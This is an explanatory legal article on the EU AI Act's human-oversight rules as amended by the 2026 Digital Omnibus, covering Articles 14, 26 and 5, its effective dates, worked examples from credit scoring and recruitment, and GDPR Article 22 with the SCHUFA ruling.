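# Human oversight under the EU AI Act, and its limits in aviation, finance and war

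## The AI Act and the basic forms of human control

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages that run to August 2028. Its rule on human oversight requires that people be able to monitor certain AI systems while they run, and to disregard, override or stop them. Before the Act, aviation, securities trading and the armed forces each had to decide what a person can do about a machine that acts by itself, and the Act leaves most of their answers in place.

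The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026. It amended the AI Act and postponed the rules for the systems that need oversight.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Much automated decision-making does not meet this definition. For example, a program that only applies a rule somebody wrote out in full, such as refusing every applicant below a set income, would on most readings not be an AI system.

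### Risk tiers and roles

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, describes four levels. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies and authorities may use only under strict requirements. The third carries transparency duties. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound and text as artificial. Most AI systems belong to the fourth level, where the Act adds almost nothing beyond a light duty to support the AI literacy of staff. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

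The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a person or body that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in professional activity. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds such a tool for its own use is both. Broadly, the provider has to build the controls for human oversight, and the deployer has to find the people who will use them.

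According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. A bank that uses a general text model to judge mortgage applicants could therefore unexpectedly take on a provider's duties.

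Which rules apply to a system depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This gives providers some room to choose their own regime, which the Commission tries to limit in its draft guidelines. A clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

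### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

The product route depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws on the safety of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that times the closing of lift doors and detects obstacles. Even if the provider designed it only to move people efficiently, it can count as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone.

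The Digital Omnibus narrowed one half of this test. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. The other half is unchanged, so a component whose failure endangers people or property still qualifies whatever its purpose. The lift doors qualify on this second ground. The Commission applies the same distinction to household heating. An AI system that tunes combustion in a gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. A system that only learns when the family is at home is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

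Annex I also has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which include lifts, although the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection and can apply instead. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and the substantive requirements have to come from the sector's own legislation. Aviation is in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too.

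The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to policing and the courts. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk by this route, however serious its effects. One entry covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, such as a tool that turns an applicant's income and payment record into a number to support a mortgage decision.

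The European Commission reads that entry as covering systems that both assess the borrower and set the price of a loan, but not systems that only set the price. Systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud are exempt, and so are systems that assess only companies. The Commission also limits the entry to services people need to take a full part in society, which include mortgages and ordinary consumer credit but not the purchase of securities, margin trading (buying securities with borrowed money) or loans for holidays.

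Some systems on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class. The European Commission's web copy of *Article 6* lists four cases, including systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before the system reaches the market. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and scoring someone from their payment behaviour is hard to describe as anything but profiling.

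A provider cannot add a person to the process and declare the system low-risk. The European Commission says explicitly that a system's purpose decides its class and that human involvement does not change that purpose. Human involvement can at most help to show that the system's own task is minor. This reasoning seems sound, because if a human signature were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, providers could use token oversight to avoid the duty to provide real oversight.

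### When the duties start

All but the newest of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The newest, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, though some systems already on the market got a few extra months to comply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems take effect on 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028.

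As of December 2026, the Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems does not yet apply. The Act does not yet require the provider of a credit-scoring tool to design it so that people can oversee it, or the bank using the tool to assign someone to oversee it. Other laws may impose these duties.

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and guidance that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. They argue that keeping to the original schedule would have raised compliance costs without good cause. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, supports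 the point about standards, counting only one published for high-risk systems. The European Commission was also responsible for part of the delay. The Act required it to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and it published the draft on 19 May.

The rules for existing systems contain a further postponement, which may matter more. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council apply this to the type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling identical units after the deadline with no new obligations. A scoring tool that reaches its first bank in November 2027 could stay outside the oversight duty as long as its design stays the same. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it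 has no end date for systems used by private banks.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers use the same phrases to describe human control, but they do not always mean the same thing by them. A human is "in the loop" if the system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" if the system acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect.

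Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role instead of by a spatial metaphor. A person in the loop is part of making the decision and works as a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop stands outside a process that runs to its end by default, and works as a switch that can prevent, change or override the result.

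An older engineering scale ranks automation by degree and does not mark this break. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the operator does nothing, the computer therefore acts at level six but not at level five, though the two levels may feel the same to a quick and attentive operator.

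Correction can also come at different times. A supervisor may watch in real time and stop individual actions, read the logs each week and change later decisions, or set limits before the system starts and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux count all three as being on the loop, which is broader than the everyday usage. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct. The driver is out of the loop in the ordinary sense, but a person who can adjust the brake's sensitivity still has a form of control over the process, though not over a particular stop.

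The same car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route unless the driver objects. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the decision in question.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that oversight is always a form of being on the loop. They propose this definition to make language clearer, not to interpret the Act's terms. A court could well decide that a person who must approve each output is also overseeing the system. Their more useful point, that having a person in the process does not show that anyone is overseeing it, would hold either way.

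### A loan refusal, signed or monitored

Suppose a bank's AI system scores mortgage applicants and drafts a letter of refusal to those who score too low.

Suppose an AI system drafts letters refusing applications. If a clerk must sign each letter before it goes out, the clerk is in the loop, and no refusals are sent while the clerk is ill. If the letters go out automatically every evening unless a clerk holds them back during the day, the clerk is on the loop, and the letters still go out when the clerk is ill. If the clerk sees only a monthly sample of letters already sent, nobody can stop a refusal before it reaches the applicant, although what the sample reveals may help later applicants.

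The signature is the stronger safeguard in one respect, because a clerk's inattention or absence cannot by itself produce a refusal. But a clerk who has several hundred letters a day, sees only the score, and signs them all is still in the loop, since each letter needs the signature, and Baum and Laux would say that no oversight takes place. The clerk at the screen may touch only one letter in fifty and still be an overseer, given some training in where the score tends to go wrong, access to the full file, enough time, and the authority to hold a letter without asking a manager. When this clerk lets a sound refusal pass, the result for that applicant is the same, but the clerk would have stopped an unsound one. Without the authority or the time, the clerk would only be watching the letters go out.

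Neither arrangement affects the legal class. The system evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it is high-risk whether the clerk signs or watches.

In a small bank, the clerk who signs the decision may be the only person available to oversee it. Baum and Laux see a conflict in that, because the clerk is then checking a process they are part of. A clerk who has spent years using the score to judge applicants may also no longer be able to form a view without it, which makes the check less independent. Baum and Laux suggest a second layer of oversight, such as someone at head office who looks for patterns across many refusals, or a display that shows the clerk where an independent benchmark disagrees with the decision. They expect such measures to reduce the conflict but not remove it.

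### How far the Act reaches

The table gives the position for four uses of AI, based on Osborne Clarke's consolidated text and the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| Use | Reach of the AI Act | Oversight duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Direct: high-risk under Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Aircraft | Indirect: Annex I, Section B | None directly; EU aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account |
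| Trading algorithms | Outside the high-risk class: not listed in Annex III | None |
| Weapons | Excluded where the system serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | None |

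## What Articles 14 and 26 require of high-risk systems

For credit scoring and other high-risk uses, the oversight duty will apply to providers when they design a system (Article 14) and to deployers when they use it (Article 26). The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as of 27 July 2026.

The Commission can limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where existing product law gives equal protection, but the European Parliament and Council did not extend that power to Article 26. A hospital using an AI-based medical device would therefore keep its duties as a deployer even if the manufacturer followed medical device law instead of Article 14.

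### The design duty

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider cannot sell a system that nobody can understand and leave the customer to work out how to supervise it.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from the system's intended use and from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a customer ranking executive candidates with a tool built to assess engineers. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and it does not make up for failing to meet them.

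Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button that holds back a decision, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many files one person reviews in a day. The provider may use either or both, so some systems could lawfully rely on the deployer's procedures alone.

### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, and the provider has to supply a system that enables them to do it. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests measures for each ability in a guideline for companies. It is not binding, and AESIA wrote it before the Omnibus passed, but it is more concrete than the Act.

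Overseers must first understand the system's relevant capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. AESIA reasons that nobody can monitor a system without knowing how it works, so it refers providers to the Act's separate transparency rules.

Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The provision names no other bias, although people can also distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that the legislators may mind less if people wrongly reject the machine's advice than if they wrongly follow it. Providers could respond by designing systems that lead overseers to reject too much, and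 the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of those errors.

AESIA's main suggestion here is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer records whether staff notice. In its example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because in live use staff could act on a planted error.

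The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. AESIA recommends using language suited to each reader and giving counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, a family that was refused a benefit could learn the income at which the system would have proposed a payment.

Overseers must also be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. AESIA adds that the deployer may need a continuity plan so that work can go on without the system. Working without the system is fairly simple in an office but much harder in an aircraft.

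Articles 14 and 26 do not settle whether the person should be in the loop or on it. AESIA usually recommends a person in the loop for high-risk uses, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. This goes further than the Act's text. It is also in tension with Baum and Laux's view that oversight is always a form of being on the loop, though part of the disagreement is about terminology. AESIA uses "on the loop" for review after the system has acted, whereas Baum and Laux also include a person who can stop an action in time.

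### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 does require people in the loop for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The provider's measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium used such a system to find banned supporters, a guard could not turn someone away until a second person had also confirmed the match. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not simply countersign the first person's answer.

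The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force in a country without such a law would still need two people to check a match. But in these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and the Act leaves national legislators considerable room to drop the second check.

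Article 26 still provides some protection. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use such a system after the event to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They do not need it to first identify a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may never take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

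### What the qualifiers allow

Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and cost is not one of these three factors. A provider can therefore argue that a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file needs lighter measures than one that rejects applicants by itself. By the same wording, a system that acts alone in a sensitive setting needs stronger measures. AESIA similarly concludes that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the other checks on it must be.

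The words "when technically feasible" apply only to measures that the provider builds into the system. Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants runs on another company's language model. The tool's provider could say that it cannot show how the model arrived at a score, and instead instruct the customer to have a recruiter read each CV in full. On a natural reading, the qualifier excuses the provider from a particular built-in measure but not from paragraph 1, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. If no combination of measures would achieve that, the qualifier does not allow the provider to sell the system.

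The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", the loosest of these phrases. A provider can fairly say that a stop button adds little to a program that produces one list and finishes. But the paragraph does not say what the abilities must be proportionate to. Providers will want to count their own costs, while the people affected can point out that paragraph 2 mentions only risks. Laux and Ruschemeier trace such difficulties to the Act's mixed origins. Product safety law tests a product against an acceptable level of measurable risk, whereas fundamental rights law seeks the greatest possible protection for each individual.

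### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not define these terms, but they presumably cover what a clerk checking loan refusals would need, such as time and the power to hold back a refusal letter.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink gives a similar list in a commentary on Article 14, which Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises. The list covers the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. Civil servants may be formally accountable for a decision made with AI but lack the understanding or the time to influence it, which Fink describes as setting the human up for failure.

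Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and interface design among the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the other causes. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 belong together and that deployers should also have to address the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but Article 26 does not state it explicitly.

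The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions when using and monitoring the system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It may otherwise decide how to organise the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension if risks arise, and expresses doubt that the duty to follow instructions obliges deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms. If the instructions lack detail, a deployer may therefore have little to do beyond choosing competent people and supporting them.

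If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

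Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person decided. These records would show how often an overseer departs from the system's proposals. An overseer who never departs from them in six months may not be reading the files.

### The weakened duty on AI literacy

Article 4 sets a more general training duty for providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and it already applies. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, which roughly means knowing how to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Under the text that has applied since 27 July 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

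The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The original proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final version keeps a legal obligation, but one that is easy to meet. An employer who offers a sensible course has probably complied, even if few people finish it.

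The same course would not satisfy Article 26 if the people overseeing a high-risk system still lacked the necessary competence. Until Article 26 applies, however, the weaker duty in Article 4 is the only general training duty the Act imposes on their employers.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for an accounting post. It uses a tool that extracts information from each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the applicant out of 100 and ranks everyone. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is high-risk. The software firm that sells it is the provider, and the hiring company is the deployer.

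The table shows what real and nominal oversight might look like for each ability. The provider is responsible for some of the measures and the company for others.

| Ability | Compliant oversight | Merely nominal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | The recruiter knows which languages, CV formats and jobs the provider tested, and the screen flags CVs that the tool could not read properly. | The recruiter has a long manual with one overall accuracy figure. CVs with unusual layouts get low scores and nobody notices. |
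| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter practises on batches with planted errors, sees which ones slipped through, and repeats the exercise after updates. | A message says that AI can make mistakes. The recruiter clicks it away every morning. |
| Interpret the output | Each score comes with the job requirements the tool found met or unmet. The recruiter knows that a gap of two points means nothing. | The recruiter sees a number and a green bar, or an explanation that does not reflect how the tool calculated the score. |
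| Disregard or override | The recruiter can open any file, including the lowest-ranked, move an applicant up without permission, and has time to do so. | An override button exists, but each use needs a manager's approval, or the screen hides everyone below the top 20. |
| Stop in a safe state | Stopping the tool also holds back any rejection letters, and the applications go into a queue for manual review. | The ranking stops, but letters already in the queue still go out, or unread applications lapse at the deadline. |

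Interpretation may be the hardest of these for the provider to support. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation rules into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for tools of this kind. One question is about what helps overseers interpret a score, such as a list of the features that influenced it most. A provider can run more of these analyses on a model it can inspect than on another company's closed model. Under the Act, firms that build on a closed model get only high-level information about it, yet they remain responsible for the finished system. Punzi and colleagues point out that the deployer then lacks this information too and may struggle to oversee the system.

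A recruiter can face a difficult judgement even when the fairness figure is clear. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that treats a selection as unfair if one group's rate falls below 80% of the best-placed group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The rates are 30% and 40%, so the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably conclude that the process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law. That law has relied less on statistics than on context and the judgement of courts, so the recruiter has to do more than check whether the figure is above 80%.

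### Must oversight work, or only be possible?

Lawyers can read Article 14 as requiring only that people be able to oversee a system, or as requiring that their oversight be effective, and no court has yet had to decide which reading is correct.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, takes the narrower view that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Much of the wording supports this. Paragraph 1 is about systems that "can be" overseen, and under paragraph 4 the overseers "are enabled" to do certain things. Oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks, which is less than a duty to reduce them. Overseers must remain aware of automation bias, but the text does not require them to be free of it. There is also a practical argument for this view. Article 14 binds the provider, which cannot control whether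 a tired recruiter in a customer's office is paying attention.

The case for the stricter view rests mainly on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, which Laux and Ruschemeier argue makes effectiveness the legal standard. They reject the argument that a provider need only supply a warning and suitable instructions, whether or not anyone becomes more aware as a result. A duty of effective oversight would mean nothing, they argue, if nobody had to assess whether the measures worked. On their view, if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence of a breach. Paragraph 2 also supports the stricter view, since oversight that never catches anything does not prevent or minimise risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on the subject, similarly defines effective oversight by whether it makes harms rarer and less severe.

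AESIA does not explicitly take a side. It says that a human must be present at some point in the process, which conflicts with the narrower view. Its forced-error tests measure what people actually notice, but it says only that a system may include a mode for them.

The strict view can place too great a burden on the provider. Researchers cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) name four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A provider can do a great deal about power and knowledge, much less about self-control, and almost nothing about intentions. Effectiveness also depends on the task. Fink argues that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but that they can give affected individuals a hearing. A recruiter might therefore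 be effective at giving applicants a hearing while missing many wrong scores.

The best reading probably lies between the two. Article 14 requires that effective oversight be possible, and the way to test this is to see whether people manage it. If trained overseers with enough time still miss most errors, an override button on the screen does not show that they can oversee the system. But a single missed error would not show that the design was at fault.

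Suppose the provider of the ranking tool runs a trial in which trained recruiters, with a reasonable workload, catch one planted error in ten. The tool could still pass on the narrowest reading, because it has every function in paragraph 4, but it would fail on the middle one. If the recruiters instead caught nine in ten in the trial but only one in ten at a company that gave each of them 300 files a day, the provider would have a good defence under Article 14, and the company would have to answer under Article 26. Neither article sets the share of errors an overseer must catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

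## Banned uses and decisions made solely by machine

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act set conditions for using lawful systems. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, and human review does not make most of them lawful. For example, an employer breaks the law by running software that reads employees' emotions from their faces during meetings, even if a trained manager checks every reading before anyone acts on it. The ban covers using AI to infer emotions at work, and the software has already done that by the time the manager checks.

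Most of the bans also cover selling a system, so a provider can breach Article 5 before any customer appoints a human reviewer.

### What Article 5 covers

Article 5 now has ten entries, or nine practices if the two newest count as one. The table follows Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

| Banned practice | What can take a use outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour | No significant harm, and none reasonably likely |
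| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | No significant harm, and none reasonably likely |
| Realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | That person's explicit consent |
| Child sexual abuse material | A defence in national law, for example for criminal investigators |
| Social scoring | Treatment that is proportionate and stays in the context the data came from |
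| Predicting that a person will offend, solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on facts |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | No listed exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; some police uses |
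| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Three listed purposes, with authorisation |

Only the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition depend partly on what a person does with the system or its output. The others depend on factors such as purpose, harm or consent.

The bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council added them mainly in response to "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. A provider breaches the bans by supplying a system intended to produce such material. It also breaches them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A deployer is liable only if it uses the system to produce such material. An advertising agency that retouches landscapes with a badly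 protected image editor therefore commits no breach, although the editor's provider may.

The safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse, and a procedure for acting on reports, which could involve human moderators. But the provider must reliably prevent the material as well as correct reported misuse, so moderators who only remove images afterwards would probably not be enough.

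A use that is exempt from a ban is often classed as high-risk instead. The European Commission gives the example of emotion recognition in its draft guidelines. An employer may use it for medical or safety reasons, but the system is then normally high-risk. From December 2027, a manager who checks the readings would be the person responsible for oversight.

### Crime prediction

The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence when the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, behaviour or finances. "Solely" refers to the basis of the assessment, not to whether a human took part. If a program uses the ages, debts and addresses of a district's residents to rank them by their likelihood of committing burglary,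 the ranking is unlawful even if a detective reads and approves every name.

The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police who have found a suspect's fingerprint in a burgled house may use a system to help them assess the suspect's part in the burglary. The word "already" suggests that the facts must come first, so a detective could not start from a system's ranking and then look for evidence against the people at the top.

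A system that combines a profile with other evidence may fall outside the ban. It would probably still be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that assess whether particular people will offend or reoffend. The Act does not specify how much other evidence is enough, so a developer could be tempted to add one weak fact to a profile to escape the ban.

### Live facial recognition

The Act bans "real-time" remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. "Real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying the comparison.

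The police may use such a system for three purposes, and only if national law allows it:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

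A court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding must authorise each use in advance. It must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the time, place and people required. In an urgent case the police can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in an emergency they can register it later.

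The judge decides whether the police may run the system at all, which is different from overseeing what it produces. The judge also cannot authorise a search for someone suspected of an offence that is not on the list, such as shoplifting, however carefully the police plan it.

When the system finds a match, nobody may make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on that output, just as in searches after the event. This rule applies in addition to the two-person check, unless national law has removed that check. If a station camera matches a traveller to a wanted suspect, officers could presumably stop the traveller and examine an identity document, so that any arrest would rest on more than the match.

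### Leaving the high-risk class

Human work can also affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. In its draft, the European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

One exemption is for narrow procedural tasks. A system that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for can qualify, but one that scores them or labels documents "useful" and "less useful" cannot. Another exemption is for improving work that a person has already finished. The system may make the result clearer or flag errors, but it may not replace the result with a materially different one.

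A provider can also exempt a system that detects patterns in past decisions, such as one that shows a benefits office where its completed eligibility checks differ from earlier practice. The last exemption is for preparatory tasks and can cover a tool that finds the relevant legal provisions for a benefits official. A tool that recommends an outcome in the case does not qualify, even if the official makes the final decision, because the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role.

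The presence of a human does not change a system's class, so the presence of an official who cannot overturn the output does not change it either. The Commission comes closest to this case in its discussion of pattern detection, where the system must not replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". That review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must weigh the system's result together with what the first assessor considered. The passage does not mention an official who cannot change the result, but it is hard to see how that official's review could be meaningful.

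The power to override has a clearer role in Article 7, which governs changes to Annex III. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, it must take into account whether a person can override a potentially harmful decision or recommendation. This affects which uses are classed as high-risk, but it does not help the provider of a tool whose use is already listed.

The Commission also tries to close two loopholes. A tool split into modules that each look harmless is still covered if their joint output materially influences a decision, and the same applies to AI agents that act together. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, whether they profile applicants or recruiters. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions therefore loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

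Providers assess all this themselves, but they must register an exempted system in an EU database, and the authorities can reclassify it and impose penalties. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final guidelines. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Whether a person takes part in a decision matters much more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right already applies, and the AI Act leaves it intact. It is therefore more useful to someone whose bank refuses them a mortgage in December 2026 than the AI Act's oversight duty, which starts a year later.

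Article 22 is not limited to AI, so it can also cover a program that simply refuses every applicant below a set income.

By exception, a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. This human typically gets involved after the decision, when the person asks, whereas the AI Act requires an overseer to be in place whether or not anyone complains.

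Adding a human reviewer does not take a credit-scoring system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, but it may take the bank's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank therefore has good reason to add a reviewer and to argue that the decision is not made solely by machine.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case on Article 22 is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses.

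A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

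OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected it in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score already counts as a solely automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

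The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023. It divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Here the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, the court treated producing it as a decision in itself.

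The court was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In that case, SCHUFA would not have to give that information, and the bank generally could not, because it did not have it.

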